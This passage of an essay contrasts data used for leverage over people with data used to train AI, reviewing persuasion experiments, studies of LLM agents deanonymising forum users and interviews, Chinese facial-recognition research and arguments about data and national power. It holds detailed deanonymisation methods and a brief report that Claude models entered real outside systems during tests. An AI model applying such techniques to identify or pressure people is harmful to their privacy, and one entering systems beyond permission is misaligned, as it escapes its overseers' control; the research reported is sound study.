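If the data has a half-life of one month, a single copy is worth 0.12 over the five years, and continuing access is worth about 42 times as much. With a half-life of seven years, the copy is worth 3.9, and continuing access is worth about 27% more. Schneier's remark therefore applies best to passwords, current plans and recent transactions. It applies less well to the security-clearance files he mentioned elsewhere in his testimony, since many of the facts in them will remain useful for decades.

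Continuing access also reveals new secrets and shows how people respond to pressure. If the intelligence service could still read the official's email, instead of having only one copy of the archive, it might learn about a new debt or discover that the official had reported the blackmail to the ministry.

The same distinction matters for companies that train AI models. Valavi and colleagues argue that when data ages quickly, a new company with enough recent data can compete with an established company that has a huge archive. But the established company may also have more users, which gives it a larger flow of new data. If a company collects F units of data a year and its data decays at rate λ, the value of its stock approaches a ceiling of F/λ. At a decay rate of 0.1, the stock can never be worth more than ten years of new data. A competitor with twice the flow would eventually have a stock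 worth twice as much. Rapid decay therefore weakens the advantage of starting early, but not that of having more users.

Even a company that steadily collects new data has reason to keep some of its old data. When Li, Armandpour and colleagues updated their models with only the newest web pages, the models became much worse at predicting older ones. Using half new and half old text largely prevented this. With that mixture and a suitable training schedule, the updated models predicted general web text about as well as models retrained from scratch every two years, and training them took less than half the computing power.

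An intelligence service risks discovery each time it enters a ministry's database. If the ministry finds the intruder, it can cut off access but can't recall files that were already copied. A cautious service might therefore copy the personnel files once and return only for information that changes quickly, such as the ministry's current negotiating position.

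## Whether knowing the person makes AI persuasion stronger

The intelligence service might not need to threaten the official if it could change the official's mind. It could put the emails in a language model's context and have the model argue for the foreign supplier's software, perhaps by stressing how easy its records would be to audit. This would be *personalisation*, which means giving a model facts about a user so that it tailors what it says, and the emails would be leverage data. The service could instead train a model on thousands of conversations in which one party tried to change the other's mind. Those conversations would be capability data, because the model would learn from them how to persuade people in general.

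Persuasion allows the best direct comparison of the two uses of data because researchers have tried both on the same task and measured the results in the same units.

### Political conversations with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained why in writing. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. They then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 percentage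 points towards the model's side.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's context. The second was to further train models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. The third was to give the same facts to a second model that chose between possible replies. Averaged over the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, but less than a twentieth of what an average conversation achieved.

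Most of the other changes they tested had larger effects.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Facts about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
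| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible, with an average effect of 10.60 points rather than 8.34. The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o was eight times the effect of personalisation, although the versions were about the same size and differed only in their post-training.

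### What the reward model learned from other people

A *reward model* scores possible replies. The researchers trained this one, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. Whenever a participant wrote a message, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

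Suppose the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of r with the drafts' true effects. The chosen reply then beats an average draft by about

1.63 × r × s

The last experiment used 20 drafts, which raises 1.63 to 1.87. If s is small, the drafts differ little, so even perfect predictions add little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the method helped commercial models less, since their replies may be more consistent.

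The 56,283 conversations were with people other than the current participants. In a random half of the new conversations, the reward model also received the current participant's attitudes and personal details, which increased persuasion by less than a point. So for open models, records of how other people had responded to arguments helped more than facts about the person in the conversation.

The result is less clear for commercial models. The reward model's gain of 0.63 points is close to the 0.43 points from personal data, so neither kind of data was clearly more useful. Some of the gain for open models may also come from GPT-4o's general ability, because it chose replies for models as small as Llama 3.1 8B. Capability data also did not always help. Open models trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not become detectably more persuasive.

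Even without a file on the participant, a model could learn much from what the participant wrote during the conversation. This may help explain why conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, although the conversations also contained more text. The 0.43 figure therefore measures what a file adds to what people reveal as they talk. An intelligence service that could send the official only one letter might gain more from the emails.

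### GPT-4 against human debaters

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

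When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without them. This means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponent 64.4% of the time.

This comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds personal facts. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than the human baseline, a difference that could have been chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 by 1.219) gives the effect of the facts alone, an increase of about 49% in the odds. The original paper reported this increase as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher.

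The debates therefore don't contradict the larger experiments, because 150 people in each GPT-4 condition is too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same facts. But the 81.2% figure still circulates as the effect of personalisation, for example in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction.

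### Messages matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) provides better evidence that personal facts can make AI more persuasive. In four studies, ChatGPT wrote advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit readers' psychological traits, including personality, political orientation and moral values. Readers found the matched messages more persuasive than unmatched ones, and the matching also affected outcomes such as how much they were willing to pay.

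Several differences in design could explain why these results were more positive. Readers saw a fixed message and couldn't reply, so the model had no other source of information about them. The researchers also used psychological traits, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used mostly opinions and demographic facts. Some outcomes were judgments of the message itself, and people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

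*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to facts such as age or party should help only if the person cares about them, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. The large UK experiments didn't test that possibility. The paper also reports that Lin and colleagues found personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three political experiments. A fourth experiment included a group without personalisation, and the difference was not significant.

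*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), reports equally divided results from earlier work on political advertising. In one study, people judged adverts matched to their personality more persuasive than generic ones. In another, GPT-4's targeted messages did not necessarily work better than good general ones.

Wrong information about a person can make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one study, but messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If the official had changed jobs or opinions since their file was compiled, a service that used it might therefore persuade them less well than one with no file.

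### AI against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The analysis provides little evidence on personalisation, because only one of its 12 comparisons, from the GPT-4 debates, involved it. Although the analysis was published in December 2025, its search for studies ended in May, and several of the studies it found had tested GPT-3, a model from 2020.

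Newer models have since been more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations between participants and either AI models or human persuaders they didn't know. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

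| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting the AI to similar speeds and lengths eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

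One explanation the researchers suggest is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include the argument a particular person is most open to. If so, making more claims can substitute for knowing the person. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of changing someone's mind, and personal facts raise this to 20%. A debater who makes two claims has a 19% chance of making at least one persuasive claim without the facts and a 36% chance with them. A model that makes 37 claims has a 98% chance without the facts and almost 100% with them, so the facts add very little.

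This might also help reconcile the earlier results. In the GPT-4 debates, the researchers told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument could have mattered more. The explanation is uncertain because the limits changed the AI's speed, the length of its responses and the number of claims it made all at once.

Most of the persuasion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A service that wanted the official to sign something would do better to make its case shortly before the decision.

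### Personalisation over several days

People might respond differently to a model that has personal information about them if they use it repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a language model about their relationships once a day for five days. One group's model had a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life, personality and habits. Another group's model had summaries of their previous conversations, and a third group's had no personal information.

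Participants rated the first two models as much more personalised, but felt no closer to them, and in a test at the end of the week they accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions. After the first session, they were less inclined to follow the personalised models' advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap narrowed over the week for the questionnaire group. Knowledge of the person can't fully explain the initial gap, because the model with memory had no stored information about participants on the first day. It did have instructions to personalise its answers, which may have put people off.

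In an exploratory analysis, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the model that remembered them. If this result holds up, memory could help a company collect data that gives it leverage over people, even if it doesn't make the model's advice more persuasive.

### Tailored explanations and a warm tone

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a model could use someone's background to explain unfamiliar arguments. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It made the same arguments to everyone, but for some participants it drew analogies with their jobs, studies or hobbies. It also used a warm tone, with praise and emojis, for some participants.

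The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailored explanations or warmth alone made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. None of these differences carried over to decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget changed their minds, whichever assistant they used.

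The assistant told participants it was using their background, which might have seemed like a sales technique. The analogies also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding any evidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about personalised wording than about personal facts. An intelligence service would be more likely to use the official's emails to choose different arguments, and wouldn't mention having read them.

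### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The people in most of these studies had agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. Participants who already used AI supplied a profile from their existing assistant so the new one could adapt to them. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. That version raised the subject only when it fitted the conversation.

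Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage it. Even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants in the hidden group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using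 it.

Every group could supply profiles, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of personalisation. It does show that personal context and weeks of familiarity were not enough to make hidden persuasion powerful. An official whose job is buying software may be easier to reach on that subject, because the job includes meeting suppliers.

### Secrets, actions and office-holders

Most of these experiments gave the model participants' opinions, demographic facts or questionnaire answers. People are unlikely to tell a survey company about an affair or their dread of an audit. An official's emails might reveal whose judgment they trust among their colleagues, or which past failure they are determined not to repeat. Such facts could make an argument much more effective, even without blackmail, but these studies didn't test them.

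The participants were also ordinary people with little at stake. An official has to justify a contract to colleagues and auditors, which might make them harder to persuade but might also make them more interested in a detailed argument that helps them justify it. Results from one country also may not hold in another. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and found that its influence varied by country and subject.

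The average effect can also be small even if a few people are strongly affected. If personalisation moved one person in 50 by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would still be 0.43. How the effect was distributed would matter little to a campaign trying to persuade millions, because it depends on the total. It could matter a great deal to a service interested in one official, but the service would have no way to know in advance whether that official was the one in 50.

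The service would also care more about what the official did than what the official thought. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but added the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The small effect of personalisation on opinions is therefore weak evidence about its effect on actions.

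Personal data could also help a persuader choose whom to approach. The personalisation experiments didn't measure this, because they assigned people to conversations at random. In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. A foreign supplier with access to a ministry's emails might therefore gain more by using them to find an official who already prefers its software than by using them to tailor its case to one who doesn't.

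## How one kind of data can be turned into the other

Someone with a capable language model can use it to produce leverage data from public text. Officials post on forums, give talks and keep professional profiles, and the model can infer things from this text that the officials never stated. A software supplier that has never seen a ministry's emails might still find an official there who prefers its product. Someone who already has files on people can try the reverse, using those files to train a better model.

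### Working out what people didn't say

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter came from Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

The researchers tested nine models on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They first read the comments and labeled each user, where they could, for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched these labels 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 needed a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did.

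The users never confirmed the labels, so these figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers. Unlike the models, the readers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases.

All nine models are now several generations old, but comparing two of them still shows that a more capable model can profile the same users more accurately from the same data. Given identical comments, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the labels right and the largest got 66%.

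Inferred facts have limited value for blackmail. If a model infers from an official's posts that the official is in debt, the official can deny it, but a bank statement is much harder to deny. Inferences are more useful for deciding whom to approach or what to offer, because an intelligence service can benefit from being right most of the time.

### Putting names to anonymous text

Re-identification can give stronger leverage because it attaches a name to something the person really wrote. Suppose the official complained about the coming audit on a forum under a pseudonym. The post is useless to the intelligence service until it knows who wrote it.

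*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their posts, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

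People who link their accounts publicly aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They expect the misidentification rate to carry over to harder cases better than the success rate.

Two experiments used text from people whose identities the researchers didn't know. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an agent search for the publications. It found the right ones for six interviews, each of which took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The agent was just as confident about a seventh, but Li rejected that match because the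 project didn't seem to have been published yet. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged nine of its matches correct and two wrong. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Li and Lermen's team had to check the matches by hand because nobody outside Anthropic had an answer key. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) introduced a test with an answer key. The test covers 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations identified the right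 person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. When the six strongest configurations with web search reported high confidence, 89–97% of their answers were correct.

The results show that an attacker can use a model's confidence to discard most of its mistakes. They don't show how many members of the general public a model could identify, because the people tested had a public presence.

General-purpose models can now also match or beat methods that specialists designed for one dataset. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave each model a person's ratings of a few films, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous histories belonged to that person. With only two films, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the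 original method. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples.

The models sometimes made such links without being asked. In another of Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was presented as ordinary data analysis. An analyst could therefore end up with leverage data without looking for it.

### Wrong names and weak protections

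The number of wrong names depends heavily on how many of the anonymous writers are on the attacker's list at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of anonymous accounts whose owners are on the list. TPR is the share of those accounts that the attacker matches correctly, and FMR is the share that the attacker matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of the other accounts that the attacker matches to anyone.

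Suppose the intelligence service tries to match 10,000 anonymous accounts to a list of the ministry's staff, with a TPR of 50% and an FMR and FPIR of 2% each. If the staff own all the accounts, the service gets 5,000 correct matches and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 96%. If they own only 100 of the accounts, it gets 50 correct matches and still 200 wrong ones, so four out of five matches are wrong.

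The service could respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find about 9% of the people it could match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 belonged to someone on the list.

Removing names from the text gives limited protection. Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and averaged the results over 12 configurations.

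| Protection | Average share of people identified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1 |
| Software masks names, places and similar details | 62.0 |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9 |
| Removing passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1 |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2 |
| Instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6 |

Some models detected the false details but treated them as transcription errors. The instruction worked best on average, but an attacker who runs an open model can omit the instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model followed the instruction and withheld the name, its searches had already found the name.

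### Why training is a poor way to store a file on someone

Wen and Li also ran four of the models without web search to test what they had memorized in training. Three recent open models still identified 15–28% of the people, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. In about half of its correct answers with search, Kimi K3, one of the strongest models, included the person's name in a query before any search result had shown it. Without search, it still got 81% of those cases right, compared with only 25% of the cases where it had first found the name by searching.

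Training can therefore leave a model with usable knowledge of individuals, at least those who appear on many web pages. Each of the official's emails, however, would probably appear in the training text only once. Earlier research cited by Staab and colleagues found that models memorise more of a passage the more often it appears in their training data, and that larger models memorise more. Even with the books in the Kadrey case, which were far more widely available than anyone's emails, experts could recover only short passages from the model.

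A user may also be unable to tell whether a model is recalling a name or guessing it. Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave high confidence ratings to 60% of the names it proposed, up from 15% with search. The names it rated "very high" were right only 55% of the time, compared with 99% with search. A blackmailer who relied on them would threaten the wrong person almost half the time. Kimi K3's confident answers stayed accurate without search, but it gave far fewer of them.

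Putting the emails in a model's context, or letting it search them, avoids these problems. The model can quote the exact sentence, with its date and recipients. If the official changes jobs, the service can add a line to the file. A model trained on the old emails would need further training and might still confuse the two posts. The service could make a model memorise the archive by training on it hundreds of times, but it would need to have the archive already. Searching the archive would be cheaper and more accurate.

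### From police video to commercial software

The best evidence for conversion in the other direction comes from facial recognition in China. A facial-recognition program turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers. Developers commonly train the program by adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. This training passes the anonymity test as a capability use because the developer needs to know which pictures show the same person, but not who that person is. Police use the finished program for leverage when they compare a face in a crowd with the faces of people they can name.

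In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether firms that gained access to police video through government contracts went on to produce more commercial software. Comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of the data, because better firms may win more contracts, and a contract also brings money and a reputation.

The researchers therefore compared two kinds of police contract. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* explains that they called a contract "data-rich" if the police district had more surveillance cameras than average, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They looked at how each firm's output changed after it won a contract. Suppose firms released five more commercial products after a data-rich contract and three more after a data-scarce one. Money and reputation could explain the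 three that both groups gained, and the other two would be the effect of the data. The full method, called *triple differences*, adds another comparison to remove other influences.

Data-rich government contracts led firms to develop "significantly and substantially more commercial AI software" than data-scarce ones did. Yang's explanation is that engineers don't have to choose between government and commercial work, because an algorithm that recognises a suspect can also recognise a returning customer in a shop. Without that overlap, a government contract might have reduced commercial output by taking up engineers' time.

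The comparison is valid only if the two kinds of contract are otherwise alike. If districts with more cameras also offered more prestige, for example, some of the difference would be due to prestige rather than data. The researchers also counted software products, and a count doesn't show how accurate the products were.

The result is still good evidence that data collected to watch people can improve a commercial product. It is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because the police and the shops wanted nearly the same thing from the software. Footage of faces is excellent for training a model to recognise faces, but it wouldn't teach a model to write a contract or prove a theorem. Most government files don't match what a developer wants a model to do this closely.

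Governments can also find it hard to pass data on. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) reported that institutional and technical obstacles hindered data sharing between the Chinese state and companies in other sectors, and that even automated surveillance cameras had hardware and software problems.

In facial recognition, the two conversions can reinforce each other, since a state's control over protesters can help improve the technology, which could then strengthen that control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers.

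### Conversations with AI assistants

Conversations with AI assistants are unusually valuable for both uses. They contain feedback that developers use for training, as well as worries that people may not have told anyone else. If the official asked an assistant how to prepare for the audit, the log would record the problem in the official's own words, attached to an account.

A developer that wanted the log only for training could remove the name, but the re-identification results suggest that the log would often still give leverage over the person to anyone willing to work out whose it was.

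An assistant can also draw information out of its users. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a friendly conversation partner with secret instructions to discover the user's location, age and sex. In 224 conversations, it was right 59% of the time. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts, so the experiment is weak evidence about how real people would respond. In Anthropic's interviews with real people, Li noticed that the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had, without anyone intending it, brought out details that together made some projects easy to identify.

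End-to-end encryption prevents both uses of messages because only the sender and recipient can read them. An assistant built into a messaging app can undo this protection by sending readable text to the company's servers. Knodel and colleagues conclude that training shared models on such messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. They recommend processing messages on the user's device where possible, and otherwise using them only to answer that user's requests, in a form no third party can see. An assistant that followed this advice could help the official with the audit without giving the company either kind of data.

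### The dispute over an enzyme system

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell what an AI company has done with such conversations. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. It said its scientists had given the agents "only high-level direction". According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours analysing more than 200,000 genetic sequences. The system's function was still unknown.

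Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the same system at the University of Copenhagen, doubted this account. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that he had studied it for four years, and that his team had often used Claude and given it important findings. The CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

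Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to a New York Times story that the Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The team's findings could have reached the agents in at least two ways. If Anthropic had trained Claude on the conversations, the model might have learnt that this kind of pattern was worth looking for, even if it couldn't reproduce the team's results. If Anthropic's biologists had read the conversations, they could have passed on the exact details. Anthropic denies both. The agents could also have found the system on their own, since anyone who searches the right sequences can find the pattern in the viruses' DNA.

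Neither account is supported by enough evidence to settle the matter. An outside auditor could check who had opened the team's conversations. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training data predates the conversations, although that model might fail because it is less capable.

Even if Anthropic is entirely right, the Copenhagen team lost much of the value of keeping its work unpublished, because a rival with capable enough agents could make the same discovery in less than a day without seeing the team's notes.

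### Which conversion is easier

Capability seems easier to turn into leverage over people than the reverse. Someone with a capable model can try to identify an anonymous writer for a few dollars, then use the same model on the next person without further training. At $4 each, an intelligence service could investigate 10,000 accounts for $40,000. A developer would need an enormous number of files on people to improve a general model, and could often get the same improvement from other text.

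However, leverage from a widely available model is rarely exclusive. Two of the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's test were open models that anyone can download. If the service can connect the official to a forum post, a rival service can too. A stolen archive that nobody else has could be worth more than anything a model can infer from public text.

A model also can't infer a secret that has left no trace. If the official took a bribe in cash and never wrote about it, a model can't prove it by reasoning over forum posts. Other secrets are stored digitally but out of reach, in encrypted messages or on a ministry network that isn't connected to the internet. Some of these barriers may not hold against capable models. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, that Claude models had entered real outside systems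 during tests.

Leverage over people can still be used to gain AI capability without training a model. An intelligence service with damaging information about an engineer at an AI company could demand a copy of the company's best model. A few sentences about the engineer, worthless as training data, might be enough for the service to obtain a model trained on trillions of tokens, though it would face the usual difficulties of blackmail.

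## Where arguments about AI power treat the two as one

Many public arguments about data and AI power start from one use of data, either gaining leverage over people or improving AI, and reach a conclusion that depends on the other, without explaining how the holder would get from one to the other. Examples include the claim that China is the "Saudi Arabia" of data, the fear that US government records would make Elon Musk's AI company too powerful, and Yuval Noah Harari's warning about "hacking" humans. American law on exports of personal data also connects the two uses, but it states the link.

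### China as the Saudi Arabia of data

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, told a forum in September 2018 that if data were petroleum in the age of AI, China would be Saudi Arabia. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports that he expected this abundance of data to be China's most significant edge in AI. He also forecast that China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*.

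Lee was talking about commercial products, and his argument needs only capability data:

1. People in China generate more data than people anywhere else.
2. More data makes better AI.
3. China will therefore have the best AI.

*Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019), by Schneier and Jim Waldo, describes an argument from foreign-policy and defence experts that confuses the two kinds of data. These experts argue that China will dominate the next century because its government watches its citizens without restraint. The government collects those records as leverage data, to control people it can identify. The experts' conclusion depends on the records also being capability data, and they simply assume that files useful for controlling people are useful for training AI. The files also give the Chinese government very little leverage over Americans, since they cover people in China.

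Lee's second premise is weak even without this confusion, because data is much less interchangeable than oil. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is quoted in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* as saying that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A CSET paper argues that comparing two countries' total data is an oversimplification, because a country gains an advantage in one application at a time, by being the first to have the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Commercial data is of little use for most military applications. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes, where traffic data from civilian cars would not help.

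China may not have had more data than the United States. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage* (2019) describes a comparison by Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo. He judged the two countries equal in quantity, partly because American companies have users all over the world. He put China ahead in the depth of its data and in access to it, and the United States ahead in quality and diversity. In the same article, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called the Chinese data advantage a "myth" and said that computing power, talent and mathematics might matter just as much.

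Some of these rebuttals now seem to understate the importance of data volume. Schneier and Waldo pointed to AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without the human games that its predecessor had studied. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own training data, but language models needed trillions of tokens of human text. Lee was therefore right that a great deal of data would matter but wrong about which data, since most of that text came from the public web, where developers in both countries could collect it. Data from Chinese phone payments did little to help anyone build a language model. If American agencies are right that Chinese developers have relied heavily on distilling American models, the data those developers most wanted was the output of those models, which China's large population could not supply.

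The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from a body that advises Congress, offers a better argument for a Chinese advantage. It describes public text as a "commodity input" that gives little competitive advantage, because the leading developers have already used most of the open web. The brief may exaggerate how much they have used, but text that anyone can collect gives nobody a lead. The staff think the scarce data, such as factory records and sensor readings, is inside companies and machines. China has state-funded centres where people demonstrate movements to robots, and its factories produce the kind of data that robots need. The whole argument is about capability data, and it is plausible for robotics.

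The evidence that the policy is working is mixed. Official exchanges handled about 20% of Chinese data transactions in 2024, up from less than 5% in 2021. But 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, and the big technology companies prefer to keep their best data to themselves.

The brief also treats productivity, AI, intelligence collection and military strength as parts of one contest over "data as a source of national power". Its one reason for joining them is that the state can more easily use data that companies have standardised and put into circulation. That is true, but this data is mostly about Chinese firms and people. Foreign governments would worry more about the theft of their own citizens' data, a subject the staff leave to the Commission's annual report. A factory's sensor readings can help China build a better robot without helping it recruit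 American officials, so progress in one part of the contest is not evidence of progress in another.

### DOGE, xAI and elections

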